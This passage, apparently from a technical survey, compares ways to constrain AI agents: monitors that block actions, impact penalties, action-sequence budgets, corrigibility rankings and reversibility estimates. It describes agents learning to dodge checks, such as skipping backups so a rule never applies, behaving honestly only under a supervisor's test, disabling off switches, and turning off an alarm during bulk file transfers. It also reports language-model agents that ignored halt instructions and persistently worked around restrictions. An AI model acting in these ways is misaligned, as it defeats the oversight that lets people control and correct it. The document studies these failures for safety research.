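where γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over the actions available in the next state, whichever one actually follows. When the operator shuts the robot down outside, Q-learning still values being outside by the best thing the robot could have done there. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that was actually taken, so each shutdown lowers its estimate of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy instead of using the one the operator imposed.

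In the backup example, Q-learning would value the situation after a failed backup at 5, as if the agent could still delete the file. Backing up first and skipping the backup would then both be worth 5, so any small reward for a successful backup would make the agent back up first. An agent that accounts for the rule would need a reward of more than 1.25 to prefer backing up, because 0.8 × (5 + 1.25) = 5.

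However, the proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so θₜ has to stay below 1 during learning to let some forbidden actions through. A monitor that always blocks deletion after a failed backup would give Q-learning no experience from which to learn the value of 5. Developers could allow such deletions in a simulator, but not on a client's files.

An agent that ignores a monitor may also act in an order that gets some of its actions blocked. The office agent would have no reason to email the caterer before reading the deal file, so it might read the file first and then propose an email that the monitor blocks.

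### Which algorithms adapt

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalised this analysis. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds to the usual model a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. If s includes the record, a monitor can set the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescale the rest. The function can also depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act.

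They distinguish two ways an agent might work against overrides. With an adversarial state incentive, the agent steers towards situations where overrides are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. Keeping a failed backup out of the record is another example, since the record is part of the state. With an adversarial policy incentive, the agent changes its present behaviour to avoid triggering an override, for example by appearing harmless to a supervisor.

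In one experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. Ten percent of the time, the agent enters the environment it didn't choose, which guarantees exploration.

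The policies in the table appeared in all 100 training runs, and the average rewards follow from the payoffs. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, and evolution strategies adjust the whole policy based on its total reward.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
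| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent would earn an average reward of 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor and get caught. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the current one, so it avoids the supervised place but doesn't correct its behaviour there. Evolution strategies earn the most reward by behaving well only in the test. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

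The experiments also used two small grid environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of tests for problems such as agents seeking or avoiding interruption. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because they ignore changes to their actions whether these come from an override or from damage to the agent itself. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

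#### Which action enters the training data

Developers can choose how an algorithm treats an override. According to Langlois and Everitt, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if its training data contained the action it had proposed instead of the one executed. It would then treat the random moves as part of the environment. The same applies to a monitor's overrides. If proposing a deletion after a failed backup earns nothing in the training data, Q-learning adapts to the rule and has a reason to skip the backup.

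*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) lists four ways of training on an action that a safety check has changed. The algorithm can learn from the proposed action, from the proposed action with a penalty, from the executed action, or from both the penalised proposal and the executed action. The paper also describes masking, in which the agent can choose only from permitted actions. In its version of Q-learning with masking, the update takes the maximum over only the actions permitted in the next state. After a failed backup, that maximum no longer includes deletion, so the value of starting with a backup falls from 5 to 4 and the avoidance incentive returns. Adopting masking to make training safer could therefore remove the indifference that makes Q-learning safely interruptible.

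The theory is less informative about policy-gradient methods, which developers usually use to train language-model agents. These methods make choices that led to high reward more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. If the reward comes from complete runs with an active monitor, training seems closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, because a plan that avoids blocks earns more reward and becomes more likely.

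### Blocks, penalties and trained restraint

Unlike a hard block, a penalty leaves the forbidden action available, so the agent may still take it if it expects the benefit to outweigh the penalty.

Suppose the firm replaces the enabling rule with a penalty of 3 for deleting a file without a successful backup. An agent that skips the backup earns 5 − 3 = 2. If it backs up first, it earns 5 when the backup succeeds. When the backup fails, it can still delete the file and earn 2, so it expects to earn 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. The penalty makes the agent attempt a backup but doesn't stop it from deleting the file if the backup fails. To prevent that, the firm would need a penalty above 5, so it would have to know what deletion is worth to the agent.

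If the penalty applies only to deletion after a failed backup, the agent still does best by skipping the backup, however large the penalty is. A rule that rewards this kind of avoidance therefore has the same flaw whether it uses a block or a penalty.

Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of hard block on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. The three were masking, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, and projection, which picks the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. All three kept the systems safe, and replacement worked best on average across five learning algorithms. Penalising the agent each time the safety check intervened improved training further. But these tasks had no checks for the agent to avoid, so the results don't show how such a penalty would affect the decision to make a backup. The penalty could bring the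 incentive back by teaching an algorithm about a block it would otherwise ignore.

Developers can also train an agent to respect its record without enforcement. This training might restrain the agent where the monitor has a gap, but Elkoussy and Perez's training experiment showed that it carries no guarantee. Training on a compliance score doesn't remove avoidance either, because an agent can comply perfectly with the rule on failed backups by always skipping the backup.

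### How current agents respond to blocks

There is little published evidence on how agents plan under such a constraint. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents stop when asked. Partway through a server check, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received an instruction to halt, and they did not stop in any of the 40 runs. No agent mentioned the instruction when it appeared in a command's output. All 20 agents that received it as a message in the conversation acknowledged it but carried on.

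Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs with the same set-up. In a separate test with six models, a program that ended the run when it detected the instruction stopped all 120 runs, compared with 23% when the agent had to stop itself. The 120 stops mainly confirm that the program worked as designed. The study is small and its models are no longer current, but it shows that an agent may read an entry in its record, understand it and still not obey it.

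*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 89 command-line tasks under real restrictions. The strictest policy limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents learned about the restrictions only from error messages.

| Outcome on the 82 tasks that remained solvable | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
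|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up, and runs that hit the network block had an average of 10.5 refused connections. Davidovich and colleagues also studied one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex program, on two tasks with 100 runs under each policy. The typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built alternatives, such as by compiling tools from source or substituting other data.

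An agent that builds an alternative isn't necessarily violating a rule. For example, if a system folder is read-only, the agent can legitimately install a tool in a folder where it may write. But an agent that looks this persistently for another route will also find routes that a rule's author forgot to cover.

These blocks didn't depend on the agent's earlier actions, and nobody retrained the agents under them, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents reorder actions or avoid restrictive entries. A direct test could give agents the file-deletion task under the rule on failed backups, the enabling rule and no rule, and count how often they make a backup. Repeating the count after training with the monitor on would show whether the agents had learned to avoid the check.

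## Comparison with impact measures

An impact measure penalises an agent for how much it changes the world, or its own abilities, whichever actions it uses. A rule about actions, by contrast, has to anticipate every route to the same result. For example, downloading a tool and building it from source leave different entries in the record, although the computer ends up in much the same condition. With an impact measure, the designer doesn't have to list actions, but must describe the world and decide what to compare it with.

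### A baseline and a deviation

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early version of the idea. They wanted an AI with a goal such as filtering spam to achieve it without changing anything else that matters, which rules out shutting down the internet. The AI would maximise

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the goal, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They cap u but not R, so success can never pay for unlimited impact. To define R, they compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which nobody managed to switch it on. One suggestion is to describe both worlds by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measure how far the AI shifts their probabilities. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb some of them.

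Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β is a weight.

A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty. In their examples, an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but an agent making an omelette should still break the eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would prevent the agent from making the omelette, however large the reward.

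### Relative reachability

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs under policy π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting there. The unreachability of the baseline is then 1 − R(s; s′).

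Suppose the office agent's world consists of two files, which it can delete but not restore. If it deletes one file, it can't return to the baseline, so unreachability is 1. Deleting the second file leaves unreachability at 1, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to spare it. A label has the same weakness, because once the agent has acquired it, repeating the action adds nothing.

Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states x:

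d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The two files give four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while both files exist. After it deletes one file, it can reach two, so with γ = 1 the deviation is 0.5. After it deletes both, it can reach only one, and the deviation rises to 0.75, so the second deletion now adds to the penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to R_N, which the agent doesn't pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total reward it could get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

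Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Scale(s) is typically the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which expresses the penalty as a fraction of the agent's overall ability. The reasoning behind the penalty is that breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers meant but failed to write down. The auxiliary goals therefore don't have to include the intended one. In Turner and colleagues' tests, five random auxiliary goals were enough.

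The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing, and a measure of losses alone would not penalise that. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

Too large a weight λ can also stop the agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, after which the agent could achieve none of the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equalled the scale, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

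### Three baselines and the gridworld results

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. An impact measure that uses this baseline penalizes the agent even for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

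The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. It removes the motive to interfere with the sushi but creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase will fall off a belt and break unless the agent rescues it, and the agent earns a reward for the rescue. The agent is then penalized because the vase is intact, whereas in the baseline it is broken. To stop the penalties, the agent can put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

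The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the latest step only. A measure that uses it penalises each change once, so breaking the vase afterwards gains nothing. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The methods in both papers therefore simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing after the latest step, with and without its latest action.

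Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing the rescue of a vase, and stopping a pallet that was unrelated to its task.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
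| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

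Relative reachability failed the vase test because of its baseline, and it failed the off-switch test because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their own design choices. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments partly support this. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well on the sushi, vase and crate problems. Unreachability failed the crate problem with every baseline.

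These results from 2018 and 2019 show which incentives each formula creates, but they are weak evidence about realistic settings. The penalised agents in the table planned with perfect models of their worlds. A model-free version of attainable utility preservation disabled the off switch. Exact relative reachability also compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld.

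### A 2026 test with language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation so that it needs no list of states. Several "overseers", which can be small language models, give each possible action a score qᵢ. The system picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the main model's own rating and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. After each step it updates the weight:

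λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the loss from the latest action, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η is a step size.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for matters such as harm and honesty. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. With a target of 10%, the results over ten runs per game were:

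| Game | Violations, no penalty | Violations, with penalty | Reward, no penalty | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 21.5% | 10.9% | 54.0 | 49.0 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 30.0% | 8.2% | 435.0 | 332.2 |

The method roughly halved violations in one game with little loss of reward, and cut them by nearly three-quarters in the other while giving up about a quarter of the reward. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and the system used those counts both to select the baseline action and to decide when to tighten the constraint. The match with the target is therefore weak evidence about violations that the model overlooked. Overman and Bayati also tried the method on a coding agent and again kept violations close to the chosen rate.

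The penalty covers only the next action, but its weight, λ, summarizes the history. With the settings used in the games, η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel a violation. This limits the rate of violations, but their total number can keep growing in a long run. Overman and Bayati accept that the method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes.

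Overman and Bayati also compared the adaptive agent with one using attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight, in a gridworld where an agent must avoid trampling animals that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In one 70-step run per season, the adaptive agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). They defend the winter result on the grounds that the adaptive agent explored far more of the grid. Over both runs, it did slightly more harm (116 against 107).

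### What each method remembers

Suppose the office agent has to move a large batch of client files, and an alarm warns staff about bulk transfers. The agent switches the alarm off, moves the files, and switches the alarm back on. For simplicity, the deviation ignores the files and equals 1 whenever the alarm's setting differs from the baseline.

| Action | Starting-state penalty | Stepwise penalty | Action record |
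|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the alarm off | 1 | 1 | Alarm off |
| Move the files | 1 | 0 | Alarm off, files moved |
| Switch the alarm on | 0 | 1 | Alarm off, files moved, alarm on |
| Any later action | 0 | 0 | All three entries remain |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for as long as the alarm is off, so the agent has a reason to restore it quickly. Once the alarm is back on, the penalty is the same as if the agent had never touched it. The inaction baseline gives the same penalties here, because the alarm would have stayed on if the agent had done nothing.

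The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for switching the alarm back on, since doing nothing would have left it off. After moving the files, the agent therefore does better by leaving the alarm off. A measure that counts only losses would remove this penalty but still give the agent no reason to restore the alarm. Relative reachability with γ = 1 would not penalize the agent for the alarm at any step, because the agent could always have switched it back on.

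Only the record shows that the transfer took place while the alarm was off. A monitor could therefore have blocked the transfer under a rule that forbids bulk transfers after the agent disables an alarm, until a person has checked the alarm. But if the command to switch the alarm back on fails without an error message, the record looks complete while the alarm stays off. Comparing states would detect this, provided someone measures the alarm's actual state.

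#### Offsetting and restoration

Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is bad offsetting, but switching the alarm back on is what the employer wants. The inaction baseline encourages both, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. A budget that deducts a fixed amount for each recorded action, and doesn't restore it when the agent undoes the action, resembles the stepwise baseline. It doesn't encourage bad offsetting, but it doesn't reward cleaning up either. To reward cleaning up, the employer could restore the amount, but then an agent could also regain budget by undoing something useful. A separate rule that the agent may not start a new task until the alarm is on would be safer, because it specifies the restoration the employer wants.

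#### Doing nothing as the safe default

A rule about recorded actions needs no baseline state, so the designer doesn't have to predict how the world would have developed without the agent. But the rule and the two inaction baselines all depend on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside anyway, so a stepwise penalty doesn't count the agent's spilling it. Blocking a steering command is worse, because the agent then actually does nothing. In both cases the designer has to choose a better default, such as following the road, and that default differs by task.

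#### Blame for what others do

In 2018, Turner (TurnTrout) described a dilemma for impact measures. If a measure penalizes the agent for the effects of other people's actions, the agent has a reason to stop people from acting. If it doesn't, the agent has a reason to get other people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself.

A constraint based on a record of the agent's own actions doesn't hold the agent responsible for what others do. If a colleague deletes a contract, the office agent's record contains no deletion, so the agent has no reason to interfere with her. But if the agent emails her to ask for the deletion, the record contains only an email to a colleague, which doesn't count against the budget described earlier. A stepwise measure could penalize the agent for the deletion if its simulation included a model of the colleague that predicted her response. A constraint based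 on the record would instead need a rule that treats asking for a deletion like carrying one out.

### When an agent gains by restricting itself

An agent with consistent preferences normally gains nothing by removing its own options, since it can decline them later. Impact penalties can make removing options worthwhile, and Armstrong used attainable utility preservation to show how.

The argument also works for the office agent. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to copy the client archive, which the agent isn't trying to do. Copying it immediately is worth 8, and the value halves with each step of delay. The archive is three steps away at the start, so the attainable value is 1. The agent's real task takes it to within one step of the archive and back, so the attainable value goes from 1 to 2, 4, 2 and 1. The absolute changes, relative to doing nothing at each step and ignoring any common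 scaling, are 1, 2, 2 and 1, for a total penalty of 6.

Suppose the agent can start by disabling its own copy command for the rest of the session. The attainable value falls from 1 to 0, so the agent incurs a penalty of 1. The value then stays at 0 wherever the agent goes, so the task adds no further penalty. The agent would give up almost 5 units of reward for the chance to disable the command, even though it never meant to use the command. It carries out the same task in both cases, and only the measured impact differs. Losing a copy command may be harmless, but an agent could have the same motive to disable something its employer wants it to keep, such as the ability to restore backups.

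*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) attributes the inconsistency to the penalty's dependence on the best the agent could do with its available actions, rather than to the stepwise baseline resetting every turn. If the penalty compared the present state with a baseline state without this optimisation, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would have no reason to restrict its later choices. By this reasoning, relative reachability has the same problem, because R(x; y) also assumes the agent's best policy. Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables avoid the problem because they describe the world, not what the agent could do in it.

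One reply is that the restriction belongs in the description of the state. The copy command would then work in one state and not in another, with the same list of actions in both. The penalty becomes a function of states, and the agent is formally consistent. Armstrong grants this but notes that the two descriptions are almost completely equivalent. The agent's behaviour doesn't change, because it still steers into a state where the action has no effect, even though this no longer counts as removing an action from its future self.

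A budget that deducts a fixed amount for each recorded action avoids this incentive. The deduction for opening a folder doesn't depend on what the agent could do next, so the agent can't reduce it by disabling the copy command. The agent may still arrange its early actions to keep later permissions, as it may under any rule based on history.

### Regulating action sequences instead of states

Osogami focused on actions partly because impact measures require observing states. He considers research on impact measures worthwhile, but says that they work only in fairly simple environments and that few researchers have studied them where an agent sees only part of the world. Overman and Bayati's games weaken this objection somewhat, since their overseers scored text without a complete list of states, though the overseers still had to judge what each action would lead to.

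Osogami also criticizes regulation based on computing power. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. He argues that this threshold misses agents that gain much of their ability from computation while they run. Limiting that computation would be difficult too, because several parties can run the same agent in parallel, one run can reuse the stored results of another, and training is hard to separate from use when an agent keeps learning. Actions can be counted regardless of the computation used to choose them.

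Osogami first presented the proposal as regulation by autonomous action sequences. A later version, retitled *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, emphasizes autonomy and uses action sequences to measure it. The record therefore has to include human interventions as well as the agent's actions. If the office agent takes the same hundred actions on two days, and a manager reviews each one only on the second day, the two action sequences are identical but the agent was autonomous only on the first day.

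The proposal's main difficulty is that an action doesn't reliably indicate its effects. "Delete draft.txt" may remove a scratch file or the only copy of a contract. The agent can also destroy the contract in several ways, such as deleting it, overwriting it with blanks, or moving it to a folder that another program empties every night. An impact measure whose states include the contract would treat these three methods alike, but in the action history they look unrelated, and moving the file looks harmless.

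Osogami's general criterion is that a sequence has low risk if it is similar enough to one that experience has shown to be very safe. The cap on length is the simplest version. In the contract example, the result depends on what counts as similar. If actions are compared by name, moving a file to the dangerous folder resembles thousands of harmless moves. Comparing them by their effects requires somebody to observe or predict those effects, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

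He warns that an agent may act harmlessly until a date it has chosen in advance. This warning also applies to the cap, because any number of safe sequences of T − 1 actions before that date would be poor evidence about the safety of T actions after it.

### Charging impact to a budget

A designer can combine the two approaches by counting each action's measured impact toward a cumulative budget. If dₜ is the stepwise deviation caused by action t, the monitor blocks any action that would take the sum of the dₜ over a limit B. The alarm episode would then add 2 to the sum, and repeating it ten times would add 20, even though the alarm returns to its starting state each time.

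This also prevents an agent from making a large change cheaply by splitting it into small steps. Suppose nothing changes unless the agent acts, and V(sₜ) is some attainable value after step t. Then

Σₜ |V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)| ≥ |V(s_T) − V(s₀)|,

so the charges for the separate steps add up to at least the overall change.

However, the budget has the same weaknesses as the impact measurement it relies on. The monitor needs a model that can predict an action's impact before the action runs. An agent that disables its copy command would also use 1 unit instead of 6 on the same task. To limit this, the monitor could deduct either the measured impact or a fixed amount for that type of action, whichever is larger. The agent could then never get the deduction below the fixed amount by manipulating the measurement, and an action that nobody thought to list would still use up the budget if it had a large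 predicted effect.

### Ranking low impact below obedience

A designer can also combine impact with other requirements by ranking them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in this order of priority:

1. Deference, which rewards the agent for proposing an action and waiting for a person's answer.
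2. Switch access, which penalises changes to the chance that the off switch will work.
3. Truthfulness in everything the agent tells people.
4. Low impact, based on attainable utility preservation.
5. Usefulness at the task.

The weights α₁ to α₅ are far enough apart that a lower term can't outweigh a higher one. If task usefulness lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest impact penalty the scheme must rule out, the condition for low impact is

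α₄ > (2B / c) α₅.

With B = 1 and c = 0.1, α₄ has to be more than 20 times α₅. Weights of 35, 25, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy this and the paper's other conditions. Usefulness can then change the total by at most 2, while an impact penalty of c or more subtracts at least 2.1, so no task can justify such a penalty. For example, the agent won't make an omelette if breaking the eggs brings a penalty that large. This is much stricter than Krakovna and colleagues' trade-off.

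Because low impact ranks fourth, it can never justify disobedience or lying. An agent with the opposite ranking might decide that being switched off would change too much, and resist.

Nayebi also addresses Osogami's complaint about worlds that an agent can't fully observe. The agent compares what it believes after acting, b′, with what it would believe if it had done nothing in that step, b₀. With k auxiliary goals uᵢ, the penalty is

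(1/k) Σᵢ |E[uᵢ under b₀] − E[uᵢ under b′]|.

This means the agent can compute the penalty without knowing the true state, but an agent that wrongly believes a contract has a backup will underestimate the impact of deleting it. The guarantees are theorems, and Nayebi says they are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

The theory for longer runs includes something close to a budget, a "control meter" L that starts low and rises with each action by the risk the designer assigns to it, plus some noise, up to a maximum of 1. Nayebi uses the meter only in the proofs, so nothing blocks an action when L gets high. If the agent has broken none of the safety requirements, the chance that L ever exceeds a level x in T steps is at most exp(−x²/2T). This bound is very loose. For x = 0.9, it allows a probability of 96% over ten steps and 99.6% over a hundred. A monitor could keep the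 recorded total of assigned risks from exceeding 0.9 with certainty by refusing any action that would take it higher, but the total would be only as accurate as the designer's risk estimates.

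## Comparison with reversibility requirements

A reversibility requirement limits an agent to actions that someone can undo, or makes it seek approval for other actions. The office agent's budget allows two deletions, whichever files it picks, whereas under a reversibility requirement the monitor would check whether each file has a copy. Reversibility requirements are difficult to apply because people use "undo" to describe quite different results.

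### Three senses of undoing

Exact restoration brings back the earlier state. If the office agent deletes a draft and the firm restores it from a backup, the folder contains the same data as before.

Compensation leaves the original action in place and adds another that offsets it. If a firm's agent pays a supplier twice and the supplier refunds the second payment, the firm's balance returns to the right amount. But the bank statement still shows the second payment and the refund, and the firm was without that money in between.

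In the third sense, an action is reversible if what people cared about can be restored. Nobody can unsend an email, but if an agent gave a caterer the wrong date, a quick correction fixes everything that mattered. A later message won't help if the email revealed the confidential terms of a deal.

An action can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a contract file is missing when a colleague looks for it, and the colleague tells the client that the contract doesn't exist. Putting the file back afterwards is an exact restoration, but it doesn't repair the relationship with the client.

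*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) uses an example to show that how easily the same action can be reversed depends on what people value. A robot can cross a shallow pool fastest by kicking a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different mix of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If an industrial process needs that exact mix, replacing it takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that somebody's late husband took, the loss is permanent.

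### The objection that every action is irreversible

Armstrong also objects that, strictly speaking, almost every action is irreversible. For example, restoring a draft doesn't return every molecule in the computer to its old position. A literal ban on irreversible actions would therefore stop the agent from doing almost anything. The robot also can't avoid the bucket just to be safe, because almost any action causes irreparable harm by some possible standard.

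One reply is that reversibility matters less than which options are lost. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Turner says that attainable utility preservation is hardly concerned with literal reversibility, since it measures changes in what the agent can achieve. Michael Cohen adds in another comment that for most goals, a bucket with the same salts but different molecules is just as good. The penalty for kicking the bucket would then roughly reflect the effort needed to remake the mixture. By this reasoning, a firm loses a few minutes if an agent deletes a file that has a backup, but it may lose the ability to enforce a contract if the agent deletes the only copy.

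This reply deals with the molecules but not with the husband's bathwater. Krakovna notes in the same discussion that a measure with no information about human preferences can't distinguish a treasured bucket from an ordinary one. She suggests giving some states or goals more weight, perhaps by inferring people's preferences from how they have arranged the world. Armstrong agrees that a measure needs only partial information about what people value. A firm could supply some of this information by marking the files it must not lose.

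### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, that the agent returns to the state it was in before the action. An action is reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. A version with a time limit counts only returns within K steps.

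*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) estimates reversibility from the order in which events usually happen, because calculating it exactly would require searching for a way back from every state. Events that happen in only one order suggest irreversibility. In the paper's example, a glass that falls from a table is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back up, so in a random pair of observations, either position is equally likely to come first.

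The method samples two observations from nearby moments in a run, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to tell which came first. Let ψ(x, y) be the estimated probability that y comes after x when both appear in the same run. If an action a in state s leads to state s′, its score is the average of ψ(s′, s), the chance that the old state appears after the new one. The falling glass scores 0 and the ball scores 0.5.

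Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy. A score of 0.05 therefore means that the agent returns at most 10% of the time. But the agent might fail to return only because its policy doesn't choose the actions that lead back. If the policy chooses every available action with probability above ρ, and the agent can return with certainty within K steps, the score is at least ρᴷ/2. With ρ = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.005 for K = 2 and 0.000005 for K = 5. A low score is therefore poor evidence of irreversibility when the way back is long.

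They used the score in two ways. One penalises actions that look irreversible, and the other filters them out, making the agent choose again until it picks an acceptable action. The 2021 experiments used small simulated worlds:

- In an open field, a standard agent took a shortcut and spoiled some of the grass. With the penalty, the agent stayed on the path.
- In a pole-balancing task, an agent that chose actions at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps when the filter had a suitable threshold. Standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000.
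- In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck, an agent with the penalty got stuck less often and solved nearly every level.

Ferret estimates that about half the Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push. A perfect filter would make those levels impossible, but the penalty doesn't.

#### When order is misleading

An agent's habits can look like irreversibility. If the office agent always checks its inbox before its calendar, the network may learn that this order is fixed. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce the problem by using agents whose policies keep changing and include some randomness.

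Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replace the network with a count of actual returns. After action a in state s, the agent has K steps to get back to s. The program sets y to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and updates its estimate:

Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + αy,

where α controls how quickly the estimate changes. The program penalises actions with a low Φ. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back in its previous state. In a small grid with a cliff, this cut falls by more than 99.8%, and in a simulated taxi task it cut illegal actions by at least 99.9%. Further tests attributed most of the benefit to putting the agent back. That was possible because the program controlled the simulated world, so the results measure how useful an undo button is to an agent that already has one.

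The order of observations is also uninformative once nothing changes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives the example of an object lying on the floor out of a robot's reach. Successive observations are identical, so a network that judges their order can't distinguish a permanent failure from a harmless pause. Shaik and Venkataraman instead save the simulator's state, search for a way back, and then reload the saved state. They call the resulting labels a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels seem more likely to overcount it, because a search that misses a way back labels a recoverable state as irreversible.

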